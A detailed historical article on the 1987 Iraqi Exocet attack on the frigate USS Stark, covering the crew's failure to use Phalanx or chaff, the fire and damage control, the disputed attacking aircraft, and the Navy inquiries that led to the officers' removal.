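# The 1987 attack on USS Stark and the argument for automatic ship self-defence

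## What was USS Stark's task in 1987, and what could it defend itself with?

USS Stark was a guided-missile frigate of the United States Navy. On the evening of 17 May 1987, in the central Persian Gulf, an Iraqi Mirage F1 fighter fired two Exocets at it. These French anti-ship missiles fly just above the sea at slightly less than the speed of sound. Both hit, killing thirty-seven sailors. The ship fired no weapon or decoy in its defence. The Navy's investigators blamed serious command deficiencies, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Stark also carried Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it in a setting in which it would not fire. People have argued ever since over whether the remedy is better officers or a gun that fires without an order.

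### The war on shipping and the American ships in it

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and took the war into the Gulf in 1982 to cripple the oil exports that paid for Iran's war effort. *War in the Persian Gulf* (1987), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report, says that by then Iraq sent all its oil out by pipeline, while Iran depended almost wholly on tankers. With no Iraqi oil traffic to attack, Iran attacked ships trading with Kuwait and other Arab states that backed Iraq. The report counts 314 attacks on ships between 1981 and March 1987, 107 of them in 1986. Iraq carried out 219 and Iran 95. The attacks affected fewer than one in a hundred passages through the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's only exit.

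Iraq relied heavily on aircraft. In the nine months before the attack on Stark, its air force flew 330 anti-ship missions and hit 40 ships, according to a May 1988 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. Iraqi aircraft had fired more than 100 Exocets in the Gulf. A pilot can fire an Exocet at a radar contact he has never seen. Iran had declared part of the central Gulf off-limits to all foreign ships, so an Iraqi pilot could fire at a ship inside that zone without identifying it, on the assumption that it was Iranian or bound for Iran.

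After the attack, Iraq claimed that Stark had been at least 10 miles inside the zone. American officials put the ship 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987). Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's formal inquiry, put it 20 nautical miles outside. His report of 12 June 1987, the Sharp investigation, is more authoritative than the other official inquiry because his team could cross-examine the officers. The copy the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act has the opinions blacked out but keeps many of the findings of fact.

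American warships had been in the Gulf since the late 1940s as the Middle East Force, a small squadron with its flagship at Bahrain. In its early years the force consisted of the flagship and two other warships, and the United States added two more in 1980. In March 1987 the Reagan administration offered to put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and escort them, but the first convoy did not sail until July. In May, Stark's task was to serve as a radar picket, a ship that takes up an outlying position to detect aircraft and report them. It left Manama, in Bahrain, for Radar Picket Station South at about 08:00 on 17 May. Stark also received tracks of flights over the Gulf from American AWACS aircraft, which carry a large surveillance radar and were operating from Saudi Arabia. These tracks reached the ship by data link through the destroyer USS Coontz.

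Iraq was the most likely source of a missile in these waters, but Washington leaned towards it in its war with Iran. The United States and Iraq had resumed diplomatic relations in 1984, and the Arab states that American ships were there to defend supported Iraq's war. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, and AWACS operators labelled them "strike support general" rather than "hostile". Neither Iran nor Iraq had yet attacked an American warship. The article describes Iraq as practically an ally and Stark's crew as newcomers who adopted the relaxed outlook of the ships already on station. This description of the crew's outlook is the article's interpretation, not a Navy finding, though the AWACS label gives it some support.

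### What the crew knew and what the rules allowed

On 28 February 1987, in Djibouti, the staff of the Middle East Force briefed Stark on the threat and on its rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may warn, threaten or shoot. They explained how to recognise a "ship attack profile", the typical flight of an Iraqi aircraft hunting for ships. They rated a deliberate attack on an American warship as unlikely, but indiscriminate attack as a significant danger, because a pilot might fire at a ship on his radar without establishing whose it was. (The online text of the *Proceedings* article merges these two statements and wrongly gives deliberate attack as the significant danger. The U.S. Navy's Sharp investigation has the correct version.) To reduce the risk, ships had to tell unknown aircraft their identity and position.

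The warnings became more specific in the week of the attack. On 14 May the force's staff reported that Iraqi aircraft had flown a ship attack profile in the central Gulf, and predicted more over the next two weeks. On 16 May they sent an advisory about flights on 13 and 14 May south of 27°30′ north, a line about 43 nautical miles north of where the missiles later struck Stark. They again raised the possibility of indiscriminate attack. Stark received both messages, and on 16 May its captain attended an intelligence briefing on the same flights. Iraqi aircraft flew two more ship attack profiles on the morning of 17 May.

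The rules of engagement gave a captain the responsibility, as well as the right, to take all possible measures to protect his ship. He could use necessary and proportional force in self-defence against an attack or an imminent threat of one. Evidence that an attack is imminent is called hostile intent, and it permits a ship to fire first.

Before that point, the rules set out a series of escalating warnings. A ship was first to radio a potentially hostile aircraft and ask for its identity and intentions, using a set form of words that included the aircraft's own course and speed, and to repeat the request until it had a satisfactory answer. If the aircraft kept closing without replying, gave an unclear reply, or gave a harmless one and then manoeuvred threateningly, the ship was to send a sterner message. This told the pilot that he was heading into danger, that he might face American defensive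 measures, and which course to steer to stay clear. If radio failed, the ship had to attract attention in other ways. The Navy has blacked out the list of those steps, but the instruction above it, "Do not stop after just one step", is legible, as is the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

Stark therefore had formal permission to defend itself. The *Proceedings* article objects that being permitted to act is not the same as being expected to. Before 17 May the force's commander worried mainly about mines and political incidents, and mistakenly shooting down a near-ally's aircraft would have been a serious political incident. The initial briefing might therefore have encouraged restraint. One piece of evidence on how far the crew were used to going comes from the ship's own reports, which show that Stark had not locked a fire-control radar on to any aircraft since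 joining the force. This could reflect timidity, but it fits equally well with no aircraft having given cause for a lock in those ten or eleven weeks.

### Who could order the ship to fire

A frigate's crew control its weapons from the combat information center (CIC), where they also assemble the radar picture. Captain Glenn Brindel commanded Stark but did not stand watch there. In his absence, the tactical action officer (TAO) could order the use of weapons. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief was the TAO on the evening of the attack. The second in command, executive officer Lieutenant Commander Raymond Gajan, had written authority to direct the TAO in time of danger or emergency, and could relieve him.

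The weapons control officer, whose job was to assign weapons to targets from his own console, ranked below them. On 17 May, one ensign was both weapons control officer and CIC watch officer. Enlisted fire-control technicians ran the radars that guide weapons, and one of them was responsible for both a fire-control radar and Phalanx. Other sailors tracked aircraft on the search radar or listened for foreign radars.

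The ship's condition of readiness determined how many of these seats were filled. Stark was in Condition III, with a third of the crew at battle stations. The U.S. Naval Institute article explains that, in principle, this means every weapon and sensor station has an operator and the ship can bring all its weapons into action quickly. The condition is also given a colour. In the usual air-warning code, White means that an attack is unlikely and Yellow means that it is probable. Stark's weapons control officer believed that the ship was in Condition III White, so he had not set up his console for Yellow. The U.S. Navy's investigators found that the TAO and a senior radar operator also believed it was in White. The captain believed it was in Yellow, a higher state of readiness than his watch was keeping.

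### The missile, the sensors and the weapons

All of Stark's defensive equipment had to contend with the Exocet, a missile with a nominal range of 38 nautical miles (70 km). It flies at just under the speed of sound and covers that distance in roughly four minutes. Because it is only about 14 inches across, it is a small target for radar. It also flies low enough to stay below a ship's radar horizon for much of a long flight. Stark's lookout saw one about 15 feet above the water, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff. Near the end of its flight, the missile uses its own radar to home in on the ship.

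Two of the ship's sensors could give warning. The SPS-49 was its long-range air-search radar. The SLQ-32 passively detected radar signals and compared them with a stored library, so that an operator could tell what kind of aircraft or missile was sending them. To shoot, the crew needed the Mk 92 fire-control system, which had two radars. The combined antenna system (CAS) could both search and lock on to a target, and STIR could lock on to an additional one. A lock-on guides weapons and also warns the target's pilot, whose receiver detects it.

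| Equipment | Against an aircraft | Against an Exocet |
|---|---|---|
| SPS-49 search radar | Direction and distance, at 70 miles in Stark's case | Should show the missile leaving the aircraft, but the target is small |
| SLQ-32 receiver | Identifies the aircraft's radar and registers a lock-on | Should recognise the missile's homing radar, if the library is right |
| Mk 92 radars (CAS and STIR) | Lock on for missile or gun, and warn the pilot | Little time for a lock-on |
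| Standard missile (SM-1) | The main weapon, effective at a distance | No use, by the U.S. Naval Institute article's account |
| 76 mm gun | Usable if the ship turns to give it a clear line of fire | The same limit, with seconds to aim |
| Chaff | None | Draws the missile's radar away from the ship |
| Phalanx | Only fast, low aircraft at short range | The last defence |

The ship also had .50-calibre machine guns and some shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, but neither was an effective defence against an Exocet.

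The defences in the table differ in the judgement they required. The Standard missile could shoot down an aircraft before it fired, but only if an officer decided that an Iraqi pilot, on a kind of flight Iraqi pilots made all the time, was about to attack an American ship. Chaff and Phalanx required no such judgement about the pilot, because chaff is a harmless cloud of metallised strips and Phalanx fires at missiles already on their way to the ship. But both needed preparation. Before anyone in the CIC could fire chaff, a sailor had to go on deck and arm the launchers (called SRBOC), which took about 45 seconds on the night of the attack.

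Some of Stark's equipment was faulty when it sailed. The automatic tracker for the air-search radar was out of commission, so operators had to track contacts manually. The SLQ-32's library included the Exocet, but the Navy later admitted to a problem with flawed or outdated software in these sets. Phalanx had intermittently failed one of its routine tests. U.S. Navy investigators later traced the failures to a badly connected wire in the circuits that measure the gun's elevation. The captain knew about the problem but did not report it to his superiors. His combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in "battle short", a setting that bypasses protective cut-outs, and a replacement for the part they suspected was on order. The crew had last fired the gun on 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, although the maintenance schedule called for a calibration firing about once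 a month. They wrongly believed that they could fire it only in an approved gunnery area.

### How Phalanx works, and what it leaves to a person

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars. Sailors call it a close-in weapon system, or CIWS. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Navy tested it at sea aboard USS Bigelow in 1977 and production began the next year. The U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021) places it in the inner layer of a ship's defence, against missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. It needs no help from the ship's other systems, so it can work even when the search radar's tracker is broken.

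Left to itself, the system goes through the whole engagement in order:

1. Its search radar sweeps for targets and detects one.
2. The tracking radar follows the target.
3. A computer program evaluates whether the target is a threat.
4. The gun fires.
5. The system assesses whether it has destroyed the target, and ceases fire.

When the program "evaluates" an object in the third step, it checks only whether the object moves like an anti-ship missile or a fast, low-flying aircraft. A friendly jet on the same path could fit that description.

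Phalanx does all this automatically because it has little time to shoot. Its effective range is 1,486 metres, according to Military Wiki's volunteer-written page *Phalanx CIWS*, and a missile flying at just under the speed of sound crosses that distance in about five seconds. Phalanx can start tracking the missile further out, but it has only about that long to shoot it.

How much of the sequence runs without a person depends on the mode. The U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000) describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the program picks out the threat and engages it until it is destroyed. In manual mode, the system still searches, tracks and evaluates, but it only shows a "recommend fire" signal, and an operator has to fire the gun. This description was published thirteen years after the attack, but Stark's version had at least the manual mode, since the Sharp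 investigation refers to an "AAW Manual" (anti-air warfare) setting that nobody selected. The gun stayed in standby mode, in which it has power but will not engage.

Writers on autonomous weapons describe manual mode as having a human in the loop, because each engagement needs a person's order. If that person is absent, distracted or slow, the weapon doesn't fire. Automatic mode has a human on the loop, which means the machine engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx is operator-supervised in this mode, since its operator can use an override to break off an engagement. If the operator is inattentive, the gun still fires. Aegis, the combat system of larger American warships, offers a similar choice for all of a ship's weapons.

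Five seconds is very little time to supervise the gun or to fire it. A person on the loop can realistically do most of the supervising beforehand, by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic and by keeping friendly aircraft out of its way. A person in the loop must already be at the panel, ready to fire and clear about what he will shoot at. In standby, the gun can't be used in either way until somebody changes the setting, and on Stark the technician responsible for that also had to run a fire-control radar.

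## What happened on the evening of 17 May 1987?

Rear Admiral Sharp's team of U.S. Navy investigators compiled the fullest timeline of the attack from the watch's testimony, Stark's logs and another frigate's recordings of radio traffic. These sources sometimes disagreed by a minute, and the team adjusted some of the times to fit, so every time is approximate. All times are local; some press accounts give times an hour later. The Navy has blacked out the distances from which the aircraft fired and much of what Stark's radar-warning receiver picked up. The *Stark Report*, a May 1988 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, supplies some of these details.

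### An aircraft the whole watch knew about

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Captain Brindel knew by 20:05 that an Iraqi aircraft was flying south about 200 nautical miles away. An American AWACS aircraft was tracking it, and USS Coontz kept reporting its position by radio, which Stark's watch could hear in the CIC. Coontz routinely described the flight as a ship attack profile.

Brindel stopped in the CIC at about 20:15. Before leaving, he told Lieutenant Moncrief, the TAO, to keep a close eye on the aircraft and reminded him that recent Iraqi flights had been going further south. At 20:24 the ship began a full-power run, a test of its engines at top speed, on a course of 300 degrees (roughly north-west). Brindel went up to the bridge during the run. By about 20:45 he knew that the aircraft was about 120 nautical miles to the north-west and flying towards Stark.

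At 20:50 the technician who operated Phalanx and one of the fire-control radars went to the toilet. He had permission from a more senior technician, but told neither Moncrief nor the ensign who was CIC watch officer. He was still away when the missiles hit.

Five minutes later Brindel asked from the bridge why the CIC did not have the aircraft on its own radar. An operator switched the search radar to its 80-mile setting, and the aircraft appeared 70 miles away. The U.S. Naval Institute article puts this at 20:58. The U.S. Navy's investigators give 20:58 in one finding and 21:01 in another. The first may be when the echo appeared, and the second when the operator matched it to the AWACS track. Brindel had gone to his cabin by then, and nobody told him that his ship had found the aircraft.

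### The last eleven minutes

The crew's options narrowed quickly after that. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What happened | What the crew could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Brindel tells the TAO to watch the aircraft | Everything, with almost an hour to prepare |
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves the CIC | Everything, once somebody takes his place |
| 20:58–21:01 | Stark's radar picks up the aircraft | Call the captain, radio the pilot, arm the chaff, take Phalanx out of standby |
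| 21:03 | 43 miles: the TAO holds back the radio warning | All of these |
| 21:05 | 32.5 miles: the aircraft turns towards Stark | Also lock on, turn the ship and prepare to shoot at the aircraft |
| 21:07 | 22.5 miles: the pilot fires his first missile | Use Phalanx or chaff, and turn, with about two minutes left |
| 21:08 | The pilot fires again; Stark radios him twice | Use Phalanx, or chaff once a sailor has armed it |
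| 21:09 | About 10 miles: Stark locks on to the aircraft | Use chaff or Phalanx within seconds |
| 21:09 | The missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | At most, fire chaff against the second |

Moncrief and others on watch at first assumed that the aircraft would fly harmlessly past, no closer than 11 nautical miles. At 21:02 a radar operator told Moncrief that it would pass within 4 nautical miles. In the same minute, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the aircraft's radar locked on to Stark for several seconds.

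At 21:03 the operator asked for permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." The pilot did not fire for another four minutes, and a request for identification was the mildest step in the rules of engagement. The watch was treating the flight as something to document, and the operator was already preparing to record data for the report a ship had to file after warning an aircraft.

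Coontz had handled a similar approach differently three days earlier. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside to bring its weapons to bear, put a Standard missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards Coontz. The U.S. Naval Institute article uses the episode to show what Moncrief could have done. Another crew in the same force, under the same rules, had taken these steps without firing at anyone, though that doesn't prove the steps would have turned away the pilot who attacked Stark.

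Lieutenant Commander Gajan, the executive officer, came into the CIC at about 21:04 on administrative business. He saw that the officer he wanted was busy and waited near the chart table. The U.S. Navy's investigators found that he did nothing to learn about the tactical situation. At about the same time, the senior technician sent a seaman to fetch the missing Phalanx operator. Part of the watch was dealing with a surface contact that seemed likely to pass within 1,000 yards of the ship but proved to be false.

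The staff of the Middle East Force then radioed to ask whether Stark was following the aircraft. Stark replied that it had the aircraft on radar and evaluated it as an Iraqi F-1. The watch therefore knew the aircraft was Iraqi, believed it was an F-1, and had heard repeatedly that it was hunting for a ship, but they had not concluded that the ship might be Stark.

At 21:05 the aircraft, then 32.5 miles away, turned towards Stark. A contact that stays on the same bearing while its distance shrinks is heading straight for the observer, and one sailor was tracking the aircraft continuously. But nobody in the CIC noticed the turn until 21:07, when Moncrief saw it on his screen. By then the pilot was firing his first missile. Stark's forward lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which he or the bridge crew first took for a surface contact.

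Moncrief now gave several orders in quick succession, telling the ensign to call the captain and an operator to warn the aircraft. The ensign rang Brindel's cabin and got no answer, then tried the bridge. Investigators placed Brindel in his cabin, on the same deck as the CIC, until the first hit. Moncrief next sent the ensign to the weapons control console. It had been empty, but Gajan was now sitting there, so the ensign had to ask him to get up before starting to set up the console.

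Once the missile was in the air, shooting down the aircraft would not stop it. An Exocet takes a little over two minutes to fly 22.5 miles. The radio and the fire-control radar might still have discouraged the pilot from firing a second missile, but he fired again at about 21:08, roughly when Stark first called him. That call and another in the same minute addressed an "unknown aircraft", gave its distance from Stark as 12 miles and asked it to identify itself. The second also asked for its intentions. Neither call used the wording the rules required, and the pilot did not reply.

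Also at 21:08, the aircraft's radar locked on to Stark again, for seven to ten seconds, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. A sailor got permission to go on deck and arm the chaff launchers. Once he had armed them, the watch could have fired chaff from the CIC, but nobody did.

Meanwhile, the lookout had realised he was looking at a missile, and at 21:09 he called "Missile inbound, missile inbound" over a telephone circuit. His warning reached the bridge and the sailor on the same circuit in the CIC, but never reached Moncrief. A technician was locking a fire-control radar on to the aircraft, now about 10 miles away. "Let him know who we are," said Gajan. This was the ship's first lock-on of the evening, and the officers still meant it as a message to the pilot. An officer had just begun to tell the force's staff by radio that the aircraft had twice locked on to Stark when his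 transmission stopped.

The first missile struck at 21:09. The bridge sounded general quarters, the call to battle stations. The junior officer of the deck saw another missile coming and announced it over the loudspeakers. Brindel went from his cabin to the CIC. The second missile hit 20 to 30 seconds after the first.

The U.S. Navy's investigators found that Phalanx was in standby mode throughout. The U.S. Naval Institute article describes the crew placing it in standby at 21:08, as if in response to the threat, but the Navy's finding is more authoritative. Stark also held a course of 300 degrees from the first radar contact to the second impact, although a turn would have given its weapons a clearer line of fire. Neither Moncrief nor Gajan nor the ensign ordered anyone to engage.

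### Why the missile that failed to explode did more damage

Both missiles came through the port side about 8 feet apart, at the level of the deck where much of the crew slept. *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned* (Darwin, 1988), a paper from the Navy's engineering command, traces their paths. The first missile's warhead did not explode. The missile broke into two large pieces, which tore through the sleeping quarters and past the barber shop and post office, then came to rest on the far side of the ship, about 80 feet from the entry hole. The Navy later disarmed the warhead, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The second missile exploded within about 5 feet of the hull plating.

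The dud did more harm because of its fuel. An Exocet's solid propellant contains its own oxidiser, so it burns fiercely even in a closed compartment. Both missiles had flown well short of their full range, and U.S. Navy investigators estimated that each brought about 300 pounds of burning propellant into the ship. The dud spread its propellant deep inside, while the other missile exploded so close to the ship's side that much of its blast and some of its heat went back out through the hole.

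The second missile's explosion made the fire worse. It let in air, threw bedding and belongings about the sleeping quarters, and wrecked valves in the firemain, the piping that carries seawater to the ship's hoses and sprinklers. The U.S. Naval Institute article attributes the casualties to the second missile. That can't be wholly right, since three men found dead in the chief petty officers' quarters appeared to have died from the heat or flame of the first.

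The propellant burned at an estimated 3,000 to 3,500°F. Everything combustible in the sleeping quarters caught fire almost at once, and for many hours firefighters could get no closer than about 40 feet, Darwin reports. They could stop the fire from spreading along the ship, but not upwards. Within one or two hours, heat passing through the steel deck had set fire to the radar equipment room above. Roughly two hours later the fire reached the CIC above that, which the men inside had left about an hour after the attack because of the heat.

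### How the crew saved the ship

The fire came closest to destroying Stark at the missile magazine near the bow. The first missile had broken the firemain as it entered, and the crew could restore pressure only towards the stern. Brindel ordered them to flood the magazine, but its sprinklers had no water. Sailors cooled the missiles with a hose and a portable pump, and at 23:03 Brindel stopped the engines so that the pump on the bow could keep drawing water from the sea. The crew of a commercial salvage tug, Smit Rangoon, heard that a ship was in distress and came to spray the magazine from outside. The U.S. Navy's investigators put the tug's arrival alongside at 23:30, while Darwin puts it at about 00:25. Darwin writes that the Navy could have lost the ship if the warheads in the magazine had exploded together.

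Lieutenant Art Conklin, the damage control assistant, led the firefighting at the bow. According to the editor's note to *We Gave 110% and Saved the Stark* (Conklin, 1988), the Secretary of the Navy commended him for actions "instrumental in saving the ship". He went into a burning compartment to shut firemain valves, and his hands stuck to the hot metal, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2025).

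The water that the crew poured on the fire also endangered the ship. It collected inside the hull, along with water from the broken firemain, and Stark leaned about 16 degrees to port. Gajan organised a party to cut holes in the bulkheads above the main deck to let it out. By 01:14 the men towards the stern had run out of canisters for their breathing apparatus, although the ship had carried 331, about three times its allowance. The destroyer USS Waddell arrived twenty minutes later with more, and three other American warships also sent help. The crew did most of the work, but the U.S. Naval Institute article overstates their role by claiming that they put out the fire "without assistance". The main fires were out by the evening of 18 May, but small ones kept breaking out for up to 48 hours after the attack.

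Nobody died or was seriously injured fighting the fire. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Was Ready* (1988) credits years of training. Sailors of every trade on Stark had to qualify in damage control before they could be recommended for promotion. The whole crew, including the captain, had gone through a firefighting and flooding trainer before the deployment, with sessions as late as a week before the ship sailed. After the attack, the ship still had 35 men aboard who were qualified to lead a team at the scene of a fire. The crew had practised much less with Phalanx, the weapon meant to stop an Exocet.

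The fire gutted the CIC and disabled nearly all of the combat system. According to Darwin, only Phalanx still worked, from its local controls. The U.S. Navy first estimated that repairs would cost $142 million, with a margin of error of 40 per cent. USS Conyngham towed Stark to Bahrain, and in July the frigate left for Florida under its own power.

### The dead and the injured

The attack killed 37 sailors, all enlisted men. They made up about one in six of those aboard, based on a crew total of 222 from a later U.S. Navy account. Hunt and Arevalo (2022), writing for the Navy's history office, count another 21 wounded. Most of the dead were in the sleeping quarters where the missiles entered, because many off-duty sailors were resting or asleep at that hour.

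Brad Peniston's *USS Stark, On Fire* reports that 29 men died immediately and eight later, and other popular accounts repeat these figures. If "later" means in hospital, the U.S. Navy's record doesn't support this, because recovery teams took the remains of 36 men off the ship and the thirty-seventh was missing. Some men did survive the impact and die soon afterwards. The teams found three bodies near a hatch, still wearing the emergency breathing hoods that saved several other sailors by giving them time to escape through the smoke.

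Five men were trapped in a flooding compartment whose emergency exit would open only about an inch. They got out through the hole in the ship's side, four of them by accident. A Bahraini helicopter rescued four of the men from the sea. The fifth stayed afloat alone, swimming on his back, until Waddell picked him up at 09:19, twelve hours after the attack.

### What kind of aircraft was it?

The U.S. Navy's investigators concluded that one Iraqi Mirage F1 had fired both missiles. Sharp's team had needed outside experts' advice on whether a Mirage could carry two Exocets, and this is still the weak point in the identification. Cooper's *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate* points out that the F1EQ-5, the only Iraqi Mirage then able to fire Exocets, carried just one. The first version able to carry two arrived later in 1987.

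Cooper's candidate is a Dassault Falcon 50, a business jet that a French contractor had fitted with the Mirage's radar and weapons system and delivered to Iraq that February. This would explain both the second missile and the Mirage radar signal that Stark detected. But his account of the flight relies on an Iraqi pilot he doesn't name. *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's commercial aviation blog, adds that Iraqi television showed a modified Falcon in 1989. That footage would show that Iraq had the aircraft, but not that it flew on 17 May. American officials tried to interview the pilot but never did.

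The two missiles are more consistent with the Falcon, although no official source has confirmed that it was the aircraft used. The type of aircraft has little bearing on how the crew performed, because the radar signal, course and missiles would have been the same, and the watch would still have had an Iraqi aircraft approaching on an attack profile.

### Was Stark inside the war zone?

The U.S. Navy's investigators placed Stark 20 nautical miles outside the Iranian war zone, contrary to Iraq's claim that the ship was inside it. They started from the ship's satellite position at 21:00 and added nine minutes of travel at its recorded course and speed. Even at 30 knots, a ship covers only 4.5 nautical miles in nine minutes, so no plausible error in that last step could have moved Stark inside the zone.

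Cooper places the ship only about 3 kilometres outside, but he measures from the zone that Iraq had declared. In his account, the Iraqi pilot who fired the missiles recalled a vessel moving along the edge of the prohibited area, apparently about to enter it. If his recollection is accurate, the pilot did not believe that his target was inside either.

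## What did the investigations find, and who was held responsible?

In 1987, four official inquiries looked into the attack. Rear Admiral Sharp had to establish what happened aboard Stark before, during and after it. Rear Admiral David Rogers, from the staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went to Baghdad to learn how the Iraqi pilot had come to fire. Staff of the House Armed Services Committee gathered facts for Congress, and a Navy panel under James Goodrich studied how well the ship had withstood the damage. Sharp's inquiry matters most for judging blame because only his team cross-examined the officers in charge.

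| Inquiry | Task | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (12 June) | The whole course of events on Stark | Hearings with officers and crew, logs, technical experts | All four officers under investigation came from the ship |
| Rogers (summary published 3 June) | How the pilot came to attack, and how to prevent a repeat | Iraqi officials, American tracking data | The team never met the pilot and did not assess the crew |
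| House committee staff (13 June) | An account for Congress | Interviews with enlisted sailors, a written statement from Brindel | About three days in Bahrain, and no chance to question the officers |
| Goodrich panel (published 15 October) | Damage and survivability | Technical evidence on the fire and the ship | Its recommendations concern only damage control and ship design |

### How each inquiry worked

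General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, appointed Sharp two days after the attack. Sharp and six other officers reached Bahrain on 20 May and held formal hearings from 26 May to 5 June aboard two ships that Stark was moored beside. They designated four men as parties to the investigation: Captain Brindel, Lieutenant Commander Gajan, Lieutenant Moncrief and the ensign who was CIC watch officer. Nobody on the Middle East Force staff was a party, and Sharp reported to Crist, whose command included that force. Sharp was therefore better placed to judge the watch than to judge his superiors' part in the disaster.

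The Pentagon published a four-page account of Rogers's classified report. The Los Angeles Times reported that the pilot's superiors had told the team he was experienced, understood English and was monitoring the international radio channels, but that the pilot claimed he had not heard Stark's calls. He had relied on radar alone, assumed the ship was Iranian or was helping Iran, and learned only the next day what he had hit. The two sides also agreed on procedures to prevent another attack, but the Pentagon kept those procedures secret.

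Parts of the Pentagon's account should be treated with caution. The Pentagon described all of Stark's weapons as operational, although Rogers's team had not assessed the ship's equipment and Sharp later found a fault in Phalanx. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It* reports that the Pentagon also said Iraq had modified the attacking Mirage to carry two Exocets. That would answer Cooper's main objection to the view that the attacker was a Mirage. But the claim probably came from Iraqi officials, who would have had reason to make it if they were hiding a secret aircraft.

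The House staff were in Bahrain during Sharp's hearings, but they interviewed only enlisted sailors because the four parties, on their lawyers' advice, refused to make statements. Brindel did give the congressional investigators a two-page prepared statement. Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that Les Aspin, the committee's chairman, called the findings preliminary because the panel had been unable to talk to the ship's top officers.

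The main criticisms in the House Armed Services Committee's thirty-page *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) appear in a Miami Herald story from that June, reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012). Aspin said that Stark should have radioed the pilot much sooner and turned broadside to him, so that the ship could use all its radars and weapons. The staff also blamed the pilot for not visually checking his target and for making no serious effort to monitor the emergency frequencies. This criticism is hard to reconcile with what the pilot's superiors told Rogers.

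Navy Secretary James Webb set up the Goodrich panel, whose members included the Vice Chief of Naval Operations and the head of the Navy's engineering command. The panel made thirteen recommendations, listed by the U.S. Naval Institute. Several address the problems that had nearly destroyed the ship, such as fire rising from deck to deck, the broken firemain and the dry magazine sprinklers. The panel concluded that the damage could have been worse without the crew's efforts and the ship's design, and the crew's success in saving the ship supports this. It also concluded that the Navy had an effective survivability programme, though this was senior Navy officials' judgement of their own service.

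### What Sharp concluded

The U.S. Navy blacked out most of the opinions and recommendations in its 2018 copy of Sharp's report, so his main conclusions here come from the censored October 1987 version, as quoted by journalists and in the *Proceedings* article.

Sharp concluded that the rules of engagement were sufficient. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, he found that they allowed Stark to warn the aircraft and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". He also wrote that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship against hostile intent and imminent danger, the Los Angeles Times reported.

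The House staff were more cautious, writing that nothing the crew could have done would have ruled out a hit, although the steps it failed to take could have made one less likely. The two views are compatible if Sharp meant a crew that acted while the aircraft was still approaching, and the staff were allowing for the chance that any defence might fail. But Sharp's wording puts more blame on the officers, because it implies that a competent watch would have had an adequate defence.

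Sharp criticised Brindel most harshly, concluding that he "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and had let readiness for air defence disintegrate until the CIC team could not defend the ship. The Miami Herald quoted two other phrases from the report, "total collapse" and "cascade of failures".

The legible summary contains milder criticism of the other two officers. Moncrief gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an indiscriminate attack, although he knew the aircraft could carry Exocets. Gajan had not found out what was happening, so he saw nothing wrong with how the watch was responding.

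Sharp held Iraq responsible for the attack despite the crew's failure. He called it "unprovoked and indiscriminate" and recommended a claim against the Iraqi government for the deaths and injuries, the repairs and the crew's lost possessions. He also recommended decorations for many of the crew, including a Navy Cross and a Silver Star, both posthumous.

### How Sharp's superiors responded

Sharp's report went up the chain of command, and each senior officer added an endorsement, a written statement of what he approved or changed. The U.S. Navy has blacked out much of this commentary too.

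- **General Crist, 19 June:** approved the proceedings and accepted the findings, opinions and recommendations with some exceptions, which are mostly illegible.
- **Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 22 June:** asked the Chief of Naval Operations to review the report and take any action within his responsibility.
- **Admiral Carlisle Trost, Chief of Naval Operations, 23 July:** agreed with the report as Crist had modified it, with further exceptions, and assigned recommendations to various Navy commands.
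- **Admiral Crowe, 3 September:** approved the findings, opinions and recommendations as modified.
- **Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, 14 September:** approved the procedures Sharp had followed and returned the report to the Navy for any further action.

In his endorsement of the report, Trost wrote that its primary focus was "correctly on STARK itself", and that the Navy was separately examining which chain of command would best control the ships of the Middle East Force. He therefore accepted that questions remained about the command above Brindel, but kept them out of the case against Stark's officers.

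### What happened to the three officers

The Navy acted against the officers before this review was over. On 19 June Trost relieved Brindel, Gajan and Moncrief of their duties because their immediate superiors lacked confidence in their performance, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Promising Career Goes Down in Flames* (1987). Brindel's record had been excellent until then. Stark had won eight of nine excellence awards in its area under his command, and he was weeks away from a planned transfer. The awards make it less likely that he was a generally careless officer, but they are weak evidence of how ready his watch was on 17 May.

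In his written statement to the House investigators, Brindel said that his crew had told him the aircraft was about 120 miles away and posed no threat, and that he had no reason to doubt the watch. Nobody told him when Stark's own radar found the aircraft, but the previous day's briefing and his own instruction to Moncrief show that he knew enough to check again before going to his cabin.

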